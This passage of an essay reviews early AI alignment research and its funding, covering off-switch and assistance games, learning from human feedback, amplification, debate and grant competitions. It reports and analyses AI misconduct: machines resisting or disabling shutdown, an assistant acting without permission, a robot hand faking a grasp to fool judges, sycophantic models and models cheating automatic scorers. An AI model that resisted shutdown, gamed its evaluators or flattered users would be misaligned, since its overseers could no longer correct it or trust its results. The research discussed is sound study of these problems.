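Soares and colleagues objected to relying on uncertainty before any of the Berkeley papers appeared. They imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The machine would be uncertain about what satisfies people, and might study whether opiates or stimulants work better. But if the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people, it would resist, because its uncertainty doesn't cover the part of the goal they got wrong.

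With support from MIRI, Carey (2017) made this objection precise in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In his example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1 to a person or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which value is correct. In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus for a minus, so the machine calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The faulty machine still learns from the person, but nothing she does can lower its estimate below 2, so it takes the risky action even when she tells it to shut down. The fault and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time. Averaged over all cases, the resulting loss is 2.5, which is more than she can gain from all the other cases together.

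If the programmers instead wire the machine to obey a shutdown order whatever it calculates, she can ask for the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average, but the wiring fails if the faulty machine can find a way around the button. Carey also criticised a safeguard proposed by Smitha Milli and colleagues, in which a machine obeys every order at first and acts independently later only if it has predicted those orders well. A machine that can't tell two actions apart will count its prediction as correct whichever one is ordered, and may still take the wrong one every time.

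Carey argued more broadly that people want an off switch mainly for cases in which everything else has gone wrong, so a switch that works only if the programmers made no serious mistake elsewhere is not much of a safeguard. The theorem in *The Off-Switch Game* is correct, but it assumes that the machine reasons from a sound list of possible goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had named faulty models as a subject for future work. Carey still thought it quite feasible to describe an assistance game in which a small, carefully checked module could always shut the machine down and the machine had no reason to remove it. In 2020, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* still cited his result as a way for assistance games to go wrong.

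### What if the machine knows everything?

A second objection applies even to a machine built without mistakes. A capable machine will keep learning what people want, and once it knows as much as they do, it gains nothing by asking. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, proved a version of this in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). If the machine observes everything relevant that the person observes, including her preferences, it can play perfectly without ever deferring to her.

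*The Off-Switch Game* had partly answered this in a footnote. Even if the machine knew exactly what the person wanted, the switch could still be useful, because the person may know some fact about the world that the machine lacks. The machine would then have a reason to ask. This seems right for a machine whose confidence is justified, but the two objections are more serious together, since a machine may be both confident and wrong.

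Using the earlier numbers, suppose the action is good with probability 0.6, but a fault leads the machine to calculate 0.99, and the person errs 2% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.7, so it acts despite its remaining uncertainty. In reality, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.8, so the person was right to want a say, and acting without her loses 3.8 in expected value.

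A machine may also have good reason to bypass a person who knows things that it doesn't. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
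|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 7/4 if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code, which at worst fails harmlessly, without asking. So even a perfectly aligned assistant with a perfectly rational user sometimes acts without permission for the user's benefit. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which giving the person more information, or the machine less, made the machine defer less often. Designers therefore can't count on such simple changes to make a machine more obedient.

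The Berkeley researchers had admitted another gap in 2016. Their game assumes that the machine can learn about its goal only from the person's decision about the switch. If it has other sources, it may do better to disable the switch, learn from them what the person wants, and then decide for itself.

Researchers are still working on these limits. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirmed that when a person has limited rationality, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies how much a machine can learn from ordinary behaviour. Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. If she wants tea, she always goes to the kitchen, and if she wants coffee, she is equally likely to go to the kitchen or the café. A machine that sees her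 go to the kitchen can be only two-thirds sure that she wants tea, however rational she is. The paper studies a remedy in which people choose actions that reveal more about what they want, and machines expect them to. Outside the Berkeley framework, Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposed building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argued that such systems need not manipulate people into shutting them down.

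No one has fully solved the problem, but researchers have made progress on it since 2014. With little more than pen and paper, they have proved theorems and found counterexamples and partial fixes.

### Why it stayed small

Computation was the main obstacle to using assistance games in practice. At every step, the first general method compared all the ways of assigning the person one action for each goal she might have. With five possible actions and ten possible goals, there are about 9.8 million such assignments. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) used the fact that the person knows her own goal to work out her best action for each goal separately. This made the problem exponentially smaller and also allowed for people who are not perfectly rational. Even so, researchers mostly studied small grids with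 around ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A standard reinforcement learning method failed. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warned that this could give an assistant a reason to stop the person from building.

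Their own method adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. One part of a neural network predicts what the finished house will look like, another predicts what the person will do next, and a search program uses both predictions to plan. In simulation, the assistant built about a quarter of each house and cut the person's building actions from about 200 to 158. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one. If the assistant built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others.

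This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work in a complicated setting. But the study measured whether the assistant was useful, not whether it would accept being switched off. It also compared the assistant with only the first stage of the usual training for language models. The theory is still incomplete too, because neither this method nor that of Malik and colleagues came with a proof that it learns to play as well as possible. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) tries to fill that gap with learning methods for a subclass called communication games, but notes that computing the best solution is intractable in general.

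Developers of AI assistants rely mainly on learning from human feedback, which trains a system on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. As in assistance games, the machine learns its goal from people, but this method does little to keep it uncertain about what a particular user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues left the use of assistance games in language models to future work, but suggested treating each message in a conversation as a move in the game and using a second model to judge whether the user's hidden task was completed. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when a request is unclear. No developer appears to have trained a widely used assistant like this, so the approach has so far influenced researchers' thinking about alignment much more than the way companies build products.

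### Could Russell's centre have grown faster?

On 29 August 2016, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced a founding grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. Russell was to lead the centre with seven colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. The grant was meant more to build the field than to fund any particular result. Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and build careers in it, and would establish the subject as a normal part of computer science. It had found that successful efforts to build new fields very often included setting up academic centres.

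The grant came to about $1.1 million a year. Russell estimated that with full funding the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year, more than the usual estimate of the whole field's spending in 2016. He had other money, including about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but most of it was already committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give a substantial sum soon.

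So the centre could probably have used as much as twice the funding in its first year. It might also have opened a year sooner if a donor had made the same offer in 2015. Russell would not have announced a centre without substantial new funding, and Open Philanthropy began discussing one in concrete terms only after it had made AI a major priority for 2016. The extra year would have added students and postdocs to a field that had very few.

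It is less clear how soon the centre could have spent $7 million a year. Russell described that as a later stage, and a university group needs time to recruit and train people. Open Philanthropy gave only a 50% chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with its advisors. The centre did find uses for more money. In 2019 it received a further $200,000 for graduate students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Open Philanthropy also gave $705,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that worked with the centre, partly to pay for machine learning researchers that the non-profit had hired itself. Hiring through an outside organisation was one way to expand the work without waiting for university posts.

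Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records the January 2021 renewal of the main grant, now listed at $11,955,246 over five years. That is about $2.4 million a year, more than double the founding rate but only a third of what Russell had said the centre might eventually spend.

A larger centre in 2016 could not have got the Minecraft result early just by spending more, because the work relied on AlphaZero, which DeepMind did not publish until the end of 2017. But at least some of the work on faster algorithms, better models of human error and tests with real people could have gone ahead without it. Malik and his five co-authors made the games exponentially easier to solve within two years of the first paper. A few more teams like theirs would have cost perhaps a million dollars a year each, and Russell already had colleagues at three universities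 who could have supervised them.

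## Were human feedback and amplification ready for large budgets?

Assistance games leave open how a person should teach a real neural network, and what she should do when its work is too complicated for her to judge. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", worked on both questions. His answer to the first was learning from human feedback, which had produced convincing experiments by mid-2017. For the second he proposed amplification, which gives the overseer AI assistants. By the end of 2017 he had published essays, slides and a sketch in code on amplification, but no experiments.

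### Learning a goal from pairs of clips

It is hard to write a reward for scrambling an egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, though most people can tell whether a robot has done it well. Reinforcement learning can take thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for a person to watch and score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict a person's judgments, and used its predictions as the reward.

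Their method runs three processes at once. The agent practises, and a standard algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward predicted by the second network, the reward model. A program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from the practice and shows them to a person, who says which is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them. The reward model keeps training on all the answers so far.

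Let R(A) and R(B) be the total rewards that the model predicts for clips A and B. The model's prediction of her choice is then

P(she prefers A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

As with chess ratings, only the difference between two scores matters. Suppose the model gives clip A 3 points and clip B 2 points. It predicts that she will choose A with probability 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or about 0.73. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to her actual answer, so it is 0.31 if she chooses A and 1.31 if she chooses B. If she chooses B, training changes the network to score behaviour like that in B higher and behaviour like that in A lower.

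People also make mistakes. If the model scored A ten points above B and someone pressed the wrong key, the penalty would be 10, and that one mistake could outweigh many careful answers. Christiano and his co-authors therefore assumed that each answer had a 10% chance of being random. This limits the predicted probability to 95% and the penalty for any single answer to about 3.

They tested the method on standard tasks, hiding the true reward from the agent and using it only to measure the results. Then they taught agents three behaviours that had no ready-made reward.

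| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 each | Almost as good as training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Clear learning in most games, but usually less than with the true reward |
| A one-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Flipped repeatedly and landed upright |
| A two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
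| Keeping level with other cars in a driving game | About 1,300 | Stayed level for much of the time, but changes of background confused it |

In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on people's choices beat the standard algorithm trained on the real score. An agent that drives at random rarely scores by overtaking another car, but the human judges rewarded it for getting closer to one. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

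The experiments show that the method can work, but provide little evidence of how reliably it does. Each result with human judges on the standard tasks came from a single run, and the researchers themselves judged the clips for two robotics tasks and all three new behaviours.

The experiments also revealed a fault that mattered later. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent found behaviour that the reward model scored inaccurately because it was absent from the model's training data. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The researchers addressed this by continuing to ask people for judgments as the agent changed.

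The experiments cost very little. Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run took about $25 of computing and $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage. A hundred such runs would have cost about $6,100, roughly 2% of the usual estimate of $300,000 a year for one industry safety researcher. The main expense was the salaries of people who could make deep reinforcement learning work.

Other researchers had trained systems on people's ratings and rankings since at least 2011, but only for much simpler tasks. The learning algorithms that Christiano's team used dated from 2015 and 2016, so a capable group could probably have begun a year earlier. All six members of the team worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, which could easily pay for the computing. A philanthropist could have sped up this work mainly by paying for a second team, if one was available.

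### From games to chatbots

Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017, joined OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, as Filan (2021) recounts in an interview with him. There he could apply the method to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used much the same steps as the Atari experiments. People chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained a language model to score well. Unlike in the Atari experiments, the language model first learned from human-written summaries, so it didn't start from random behaviour.

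Researchers next applied the method to written requests of any kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on people's rankings of its answers to users' requests. InstructGPT had the same architecture as GPT-3 but did what users asked more reliably. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The researchers named the 2017 and 2020 papers as the sources of their technique. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it in November 2022.

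DeepMind's *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) also built a research agenda on the idea, in which agents trained with human feedback would help people evaluate the next, more capable agents. Learning from human feedback has since become an ordinary part of machine learning. By one count, preprints on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Developers now combine it with judgments from other AI models and automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

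Learning from human feedback has reached deployed systems more clearly than any other safety work from before 2018. It was partly meant to address concerns raised by Bostrom, by Russell and in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", all of which Christiano and his co-authors cited. Some people say it mainly sped up AI development. But a funder in late 2017 could already see that the research was tractable, without knowing about the chatbots that came later.

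### What people cannot judge

A reward model can only learn what people approve of, and people make mistakes. OpenAI saw this in 2017, when it trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so it only looked as if it was holding the ball. OpenAI fixed this case by adding lines to the picture that helped the judges see depth.

The problem is harder to fix when nobody knows what the judges are missing. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) warned that a system using reinforcement learning to maximise users' reported satisfaction might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company believed this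 was partly because a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

Some of the cheating that METR found in OpenAI's newer models exploited automatic scorers instead of human judges. But replacing the scorer with a person helps only to the extent that the person can evaluate the results. A person can compare two backflips in a few seconds but can't compare two plans for a city's transport system that quickly, and waiting ten years to see which plan worked would be too slow for training.

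### A person with many assistants

Christiano had been writing about this limit since 2014. In an essay that year, he suggested that an AI system could predict how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after a few hours' thought, then take the one with the highest predicted rating, rather than pursue a goal in the world. He called this an approval-directed agent. He expected it to fail mildly if its makers got some detail wrong. For instance, an agent with a bored overseer would do careless work but would have no reason to fight her.

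The overseer still has to choose her ratings carefully. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing if it crosses, and the overseer knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a long detour only 0.01, so the agent drives onto the bridge. If she instead rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, the detour has a higher expected rating than crossing (0.995 versus 0.99), so the agent takes the detour.

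Such an agent can't do anything cleverer than its overseer can recognise as good. To address this, Christiano proposed making the overseer and the agent more capable together, in small steps. In his slides from January 2017, an expert trains a weak agent, then the two work together for longer to reach better decisions, and those decisions train the next agent (Christiano, 2017). He wrote the plan as code with a function called "hopefully_aligned_agent", and followed it with a list of "many problems to solve".

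*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest version of amplification. Let M be a model that answers questions, and let Amp(M) be a person who answers a question with help from M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M). The improved M gives the person better help, which improves Amp(M), and developers then repeat the process.

Christiano and colleagues imagined a person comparing two designs for a transport system. She might ask one copy of an AI model which design would be more useful, another which would cost less, and a third what could go wrong. She then combines the answers, making value judgments about how much risk or expense is acceptable. At first the model's answers are random and don't help her, so it learns only to copy her answers to easy questions. In the next round she can rely on it for those and answer slightly harder ones herself.

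If each question splits into three, the model imitates one person's work in the first round, four people's in the second, 13 people's in the third and about 29,500 people's in the tenth. Training teaches it to answer directly, so it doesn't have to work through all those questions each time someone uses it. If everything goes well, the result is a fast model that behaves like a very large team of copies of the person, guided by her values.

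The case for amplification assumes that several copies of a model, coordinated by a person, can do better than one copy. Human organisations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model should be easier to manage because they have no office politics. Amplification can work even if the division of labour is very inefficient, since one copy can still learn from a team that is only 10% better.

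There are also reasons to doubt amplification. A reply in the discussion of Christiano's essay *Capability amplification* argues that not every weak system can become stronger by consulting itself with little time or computing; otherwise, developers could start with a random neural network and repeat the process until it was brilliant. The reply expresses more hope in starting with a capable person and using a great deal of time and computing. It also expresses optimism that a person who could think for long enough would reach what now counts as superhuman performance. However, some questions may not split into parts that someone can understand without seeing the whole.

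### How errors build up

Mistakes in small answers can spoil the large one. Suppose every question has three sub-questions, so that two rounds of splitting give a tree of 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 answers. If each is right with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, the whole tree is right with probability 0.95¹³, or about 51%. The chance falls quickly as the tree grows:

| Answers in the tree | Each right 95% of the time | Each right 99% of the time | Each right 99.9% of the time |
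|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 13 | 51% | 88% | 98.7% |
| 40 | 13% | 67% | 96% |
| 121 | 0.2% | 30% | 89% |

This calculation is pessimistic in one way, because a wrong answer low in the tree may not affect the conclusion, and the person may notice when two answers conflict. She could also ask each yes-or-no question three times and take the majority. If the errors were independent, each answer would be right 99.3% of the time, and all 13 answers in the tree would be right about 91% of the time. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so three matching answers may be little more reliable than one. Training adds a further risk, since each round's errors become examples for the next model to imitate.

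Errors that amplification strengthens would be worse than random ones. Christiano himself wrote that it might strengthen some kinds of error, including harmful aims that a model had picked up in training, and that a model might lose its corrigibility along the way. Critics at the time doubted that any concrete version of the scheme could have all the properties it needed at once. The approach in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* therefore has the person and her assistants inspect the model repeatedly as it changes during training.

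### The first test

Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei published the first test of amplification in October 2018. They chose five puzzles with known solutions and used a short program instead of a person to split each puzzle into parts.

In one puzzle, the model has to find where a card ends up after a fixed way of shuffling 64 cards is repeated some number of times. It can look up only what a single shuffle does. To get the answer for two shuffles, the program finds where the card goes after one, then where a card in that position goes next. Once the model has learned to answer directly for two shuffles, the program can combine two such answers to get the answer for four. Five doublings reach 32 shuffles, although nobody gives the model a correct answer for more than one.

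| Puzzle | Times the program split a question during training |
|---|---|
| Where a card goes after many shuffles | 7,000 |
| The value of a variable in a chain of 64 definitions | 6,000 |
| Which label belongs to a point's group in a network | 20,000 |
| The shortest route between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

On all five puzzles, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computing per question. Errors built up, since the model and its assistants were slightly less accurate on questions that needed more levels of splitting. But the program had ways to catch errors. In the route puzzle, for example, it checked whether a proposed first step was next to the starting point, and gave no answer if the parts did not fit together.

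Amplification needed much less supervision than ordinary training. It took at most 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. At a minute each, a person would need 400 hours to produce the examples and at least 80 working years to produce the answers.

These results show that the training loop can be stable even though the model learns from a target that keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can split up difficult real questions. They expected realistic tasks to need many more examples and perhaps a high-quality language model. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) added that tasks beyond human ability were "too hard for a prototype project", and that the team had not yet used real people because doing so would have introduced complications.

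### Experiments with people alone

Researchers could test without any AI whether people can split up hard questions, by giving each part to a different person and seeing whether the group succeeded. Ought, a non-profit that Andreas Stuhlmüller started in San Francisco, ran such experiments from 2018.

In one experiment, programmers took turns on difficult puzzles, each working for ten minutes with the code and notes that earlier programmers had left. Since nobody could keep the whole problem in mind for long, the experiment tested whether notes could replace a single person's understanding.

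Another experiment, which Ought reported in early 2020, was closer to amplification. Ought's staff wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. Participants caught some false claims by finding an implausible step. But they often disagreed about whether a step was sound, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

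These results don't settle whether people can divide up difficult thinking. Ought used small tasks and expected larger trees, more kinds of evidence and better instructions to help. But the results do point to the problem in the table of errors. If participants can't agree on a single step about a film review, splitting a question into a hundred such steps won't produce a reliable answer. Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models.

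### What held amplification back?

Money for independent work on amplification was scarce. In *Funding for alignment research*, Christiano (2017) wrote in August that he planned to give out about $120,000 that year, enough to pay one person for a year at his usual rate of $10,000 a month. He had allocated $70,000 by then, and his first round was three grants totalling $40,000.

He listed far more topics than the budget could cover. Besides amplification, they included how an overseer can tell whether an AI's work is good, how few human judgments a system can learn from, and whether a mostly corrigible system would become more corrigible over time. Several of these needed only mathematics or small experiments. If he could have found ten people to do the work, a fund ten times as large could have paid them for a year.

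He may not have been able to. Christiano expected to support projects in areas he already understood, because he could evaluate those most easily, and he warned that many people would do better to follow a more traditional career. He was also doing his own research. As at Open Philanthropy, the number of good grants depended partly on how much time a few well-informed people could spend looking for them.

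The theory had problems that neither money nor language models would quickly solve. In *alba*, Paul Christiano described the code for ALBA, an early version of the scheme, as theoretical, with "deal-breaking problems" still to solve. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* explains why parts of ALBA were hard to analyze formally. A proof that amplification works would need a mathematical description of a person as a reasoner with limited computing power, and nobody had a suitable one. Even then, someone would have to show that real people fit the description.

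Language models held back only some of the work:

| Work | Did it need a good language model? | When someone did it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from people's comparisons in games and simulated robotics | No | 2017 |
| Amplification on puzzles with known answers | No | 2018 |
| Splitting questions among people | No | From 2018 |
| A theory of when amplification keeps a system aligned | No | Still unfinished |
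| Amplification with people on questions about long texts | Yes | 2021 |

OpenAI did the last of these when it trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then groups of summaries, until it had summarised the whole book, so people could judge each step without reading everything. About 5% of the book summaries were as good as ones written by people, and most were clearly worse. The experiment would have failed in 2017, because no model could then write a sensible summary of even a few pages. Researchers had much better models by the time Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million per project for alignment work with deep learning, with a deadline in January 2022.

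The experiments that did not need language models could have started earlier. Ought's experiments with people required a website, paid participants and a few able researchers, and Christiano had described the basic idea by 2016. The puzzle experiments used the Transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in June 2017, so they could not have taken quite the same form much sooner, but earlier networks could probably have handled simpler puzzles.

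A sensible budget for amplification in 2016 and 2017 might therefore have been $1 million or $2 million a year, enough for two or three small teams and some independent theorists. That would have been many times what Christiano was giving out. A foundation that wanted to spend $20 million a year would have had to put most of it into training people, or wait for better models. Even spending the smaller sum would have required someone to recruit those teams, so Dewey's preference for this kind of research did not by itself give Open Philanthropy much more to fund.

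### Scalable oversight today

Few people now use amplification in its original form, but much later research on scalable oversight keeps its central idea, that AI systems should help people supervise other AI systems. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides who is right. Like amplification, debate breaks a hard question into easier ones, but the debaters look for the weak points, so the person may have to examine only one branch of the resulting tree of questions.

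Debate had its own version of the error problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument with so many parts that an honest one can't find the flaw in a reasonable time. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed rules that prevent this under certain assumptions, so that an honest debater needs about as much computing as a dishonest one. One assumption is that the main answer doesn't depend too sensitively on small errors in the parts, and it is uncertain whether real questions meet that condition.

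In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied four games in which a weaker AI system oversees a stronger one. They estimated that when the stronger system was 400 points ahead on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in debate but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games. Larger gaps lowered the chances further. These figures depend on their model of how skill in each game grows with general ability, but they give little reason to think that current methods would be enough for systems far more capable than their overseers.

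Funding has changed more than the basic difficulty has. Hilton (2025), in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, announced a fund of over £15 million for research on alignment and controlling AI systems, more than a hundred times what Christiano planned to give out in 2017. The UK's AI Security Institute created the fund, and OpenAI has contributed $7.5 million. OpenAI said that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that it wanted to support conceptual work outside them. Outsiders could also have done conceptual work in 2017, when even the companies didn't have such models.

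## When money was offered, were there projects and people to use it?

Estimates of how much more money AI safety could have used before 2018 are partly guesswork. The best direct test available is a grant competition for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, which FLI ran with Musk's gift in early 2015 and which drew applications from researchers. It is the best test because researchers anywhere could apply, and Open Philanthropy followed the process closely and was ready to add money if good proposals were about to miss out.

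### The 2015 competition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) planned to give about $6 million to research projects by individuals or small teams and to new centres on policy and forecasting. It drew nearly 300 applicants. According to FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, 37 researchers received a total of $6.5 million, so about one applicant in eight won a grant.

Several of the winning projects were about alignment. One team planned to write software models of an agent that has to trust its own successors, a problem MIRI called Vingean reflection. Another wanted a system to do what a human operator would have done, without involving the operator in every decision. But the winners also included a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and jobs, and a series of workshops to put scattered ethicists and engineers in touch. Only part of the $6.5 million therefore went to technical alignment research.

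Howie Lempel, who worked on global catastrophic risks at Open Philanthropy, read the first-round applications with Amodei's help. According to GiveWell, they concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. In May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it expected to give at least $1 million. After attending the final panel in June, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel considered among the strongest.

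Musk's money ran out before all the good proposals were funded, which makes it hard to believe there was nothing to fund. But the judges thought about a fifth more money was enough to pay for the rest of the best ones. Lempel and Amodei had also found significantly fewer very strong proposals than they expected from FLI's early estimate.

The rules of the competition probably kept good proposals away. The schedule was short, and some applicants could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. Universities could take no more than 15% for overheads. FLI advised finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, and several told Open Philanthropy that so small a sum might not be worth the work of applying. Those finalists stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected this was part of why deep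 learning researchers, the people Karnofsky most wanted to see in AI safety, were under-represented among the winners.

How many proposals were judged good also depended on who reviewed them. Amodei, a machine learning researcher who cared about the subject, argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round, and ten advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that those ten would otherwise have been rejected at that stage. Four of them won grants. Without such a reviewer, the panel might have concluded that the field had less to offer.

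### What the extra million bought

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed the competition after its projects had run for a year and a half. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute, though FLI might still have funded some of them by cutting other grants. Judging by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Split evenly, the grant comes to about $150,000 for each of the eight, which is cheap even if only half of them produced anything useful.

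FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the whole competition, a little more than one per project, and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. Many projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, which surprised Open Philanthropy because it would have expected a single graduate student to cost more.

Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, also sorted many of the projects by how much difference the money had made. He thought four were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine more were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and probably would not have happened without the grants. But he thought at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy would have gone ahead anyway. He thought the same was probably true of something like the eight projects by people or groups in effective altruism,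 a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. By this count, 13 of the 37 projects, about a third, are fairly clear cases of new work that the money made possible. Dewey had little confidence in these judgments because nobody at Open Philanthropy had studied the projects in depth.

By 2017 Open Philanthropy was also more worried about relabelling. A professor who already works on, say, detecting unusual data can describe the project as AI safety, win a grant, and carry on as before. The field's budget then grows without adding any research. Offering more money increases this risk because it attracts more people who have no interest in the problem. A funder can guard against relabelling by talking to applicants at length, but that takes staff time.

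The score of six out of eight is weak evidence. It rests on the grantees' own reports after one year, when most projects had two years left. Open Philanthropy was grading its own grant, with help from someone who had administered the competition, and FLI's staff read the assessment before publication. Open Philanthropy did not name the projects, to protect researchers' reputations, so outsiders could not check which six had done well. It also gave no matching score for the other 29 projects, which would have shown whether the marginal projects were worse than the rest.

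Even so, the competition shows that universities could use about $2 million a year for this kind of work at short notice and on unattractive terms, and that the next few hundred thousand dollars a year were not obviously wasted. It provides much less evidence about whether they could have used $20 million. FLI could have learned more by repeating the offer every year with larger grants, but its next competition was still taking initial applications in February 2018 (Kumar 2018, *FLI January, 2018 Newsletter*).

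### Were people scarcer than money?

Many people close to the field thought it lacked suitable researchers more than it lacked money. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), an article by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gave AI safety as an example of a cause short of talent. It defined this as a cause where one more suitable worker, on a normal salary, would create much more progress than a donation equal to that salary. According to the article, the institute at Oxford and a similar centre at Cambridge had won large grants and might not be able to fill all their posts. Other rich donors, including billionaires, wanted to pay for safety researchers but did not think there were enough good ones. Higher salaries would not help much, because few people were interested and the relevant skills took years to acquire.

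The same article mentioned another group of funders, who doubted the research was tractable and were waiting for someone to prove it was. Earlier demonstrations of progress had brought in much more money. For these donors, the shortages of good researchers and funds were partly one problem, since a few strong results would have eased both.

80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017) reports an August 2016 survey of 16 organisations, including MIRI, the Oxford institute and Open Philanthropy. The average answer was 2.1 on a scale from 1 (mainly short of talent) to 5 (mainly short of money). Yet managers spent slightly more of their time on fundraising (12%) than on hiring (9%), which is surprising if they were shorter of talent than of money. 80,000 Hours suggested that they might have been investing too little in recruitment or believed that the right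 candidates did not exist.

A year later, leaders answered a more useful question in 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017): how much more good would their organisation do over three years with twice the money, and how much more with twice as many applicants of the same quality?

| | Twice the money | Twice the applicants |
|---|---|---|
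| Average, with large organisations counting for more | 28% more good | 49% more good |
| Simple average | 36% | 48% |
| Median | 28% | 40% |
| Lowest tenth of answers | 4% or less | 22% or less |
| Highest tenth of answers | 71% or more | 86% or more |

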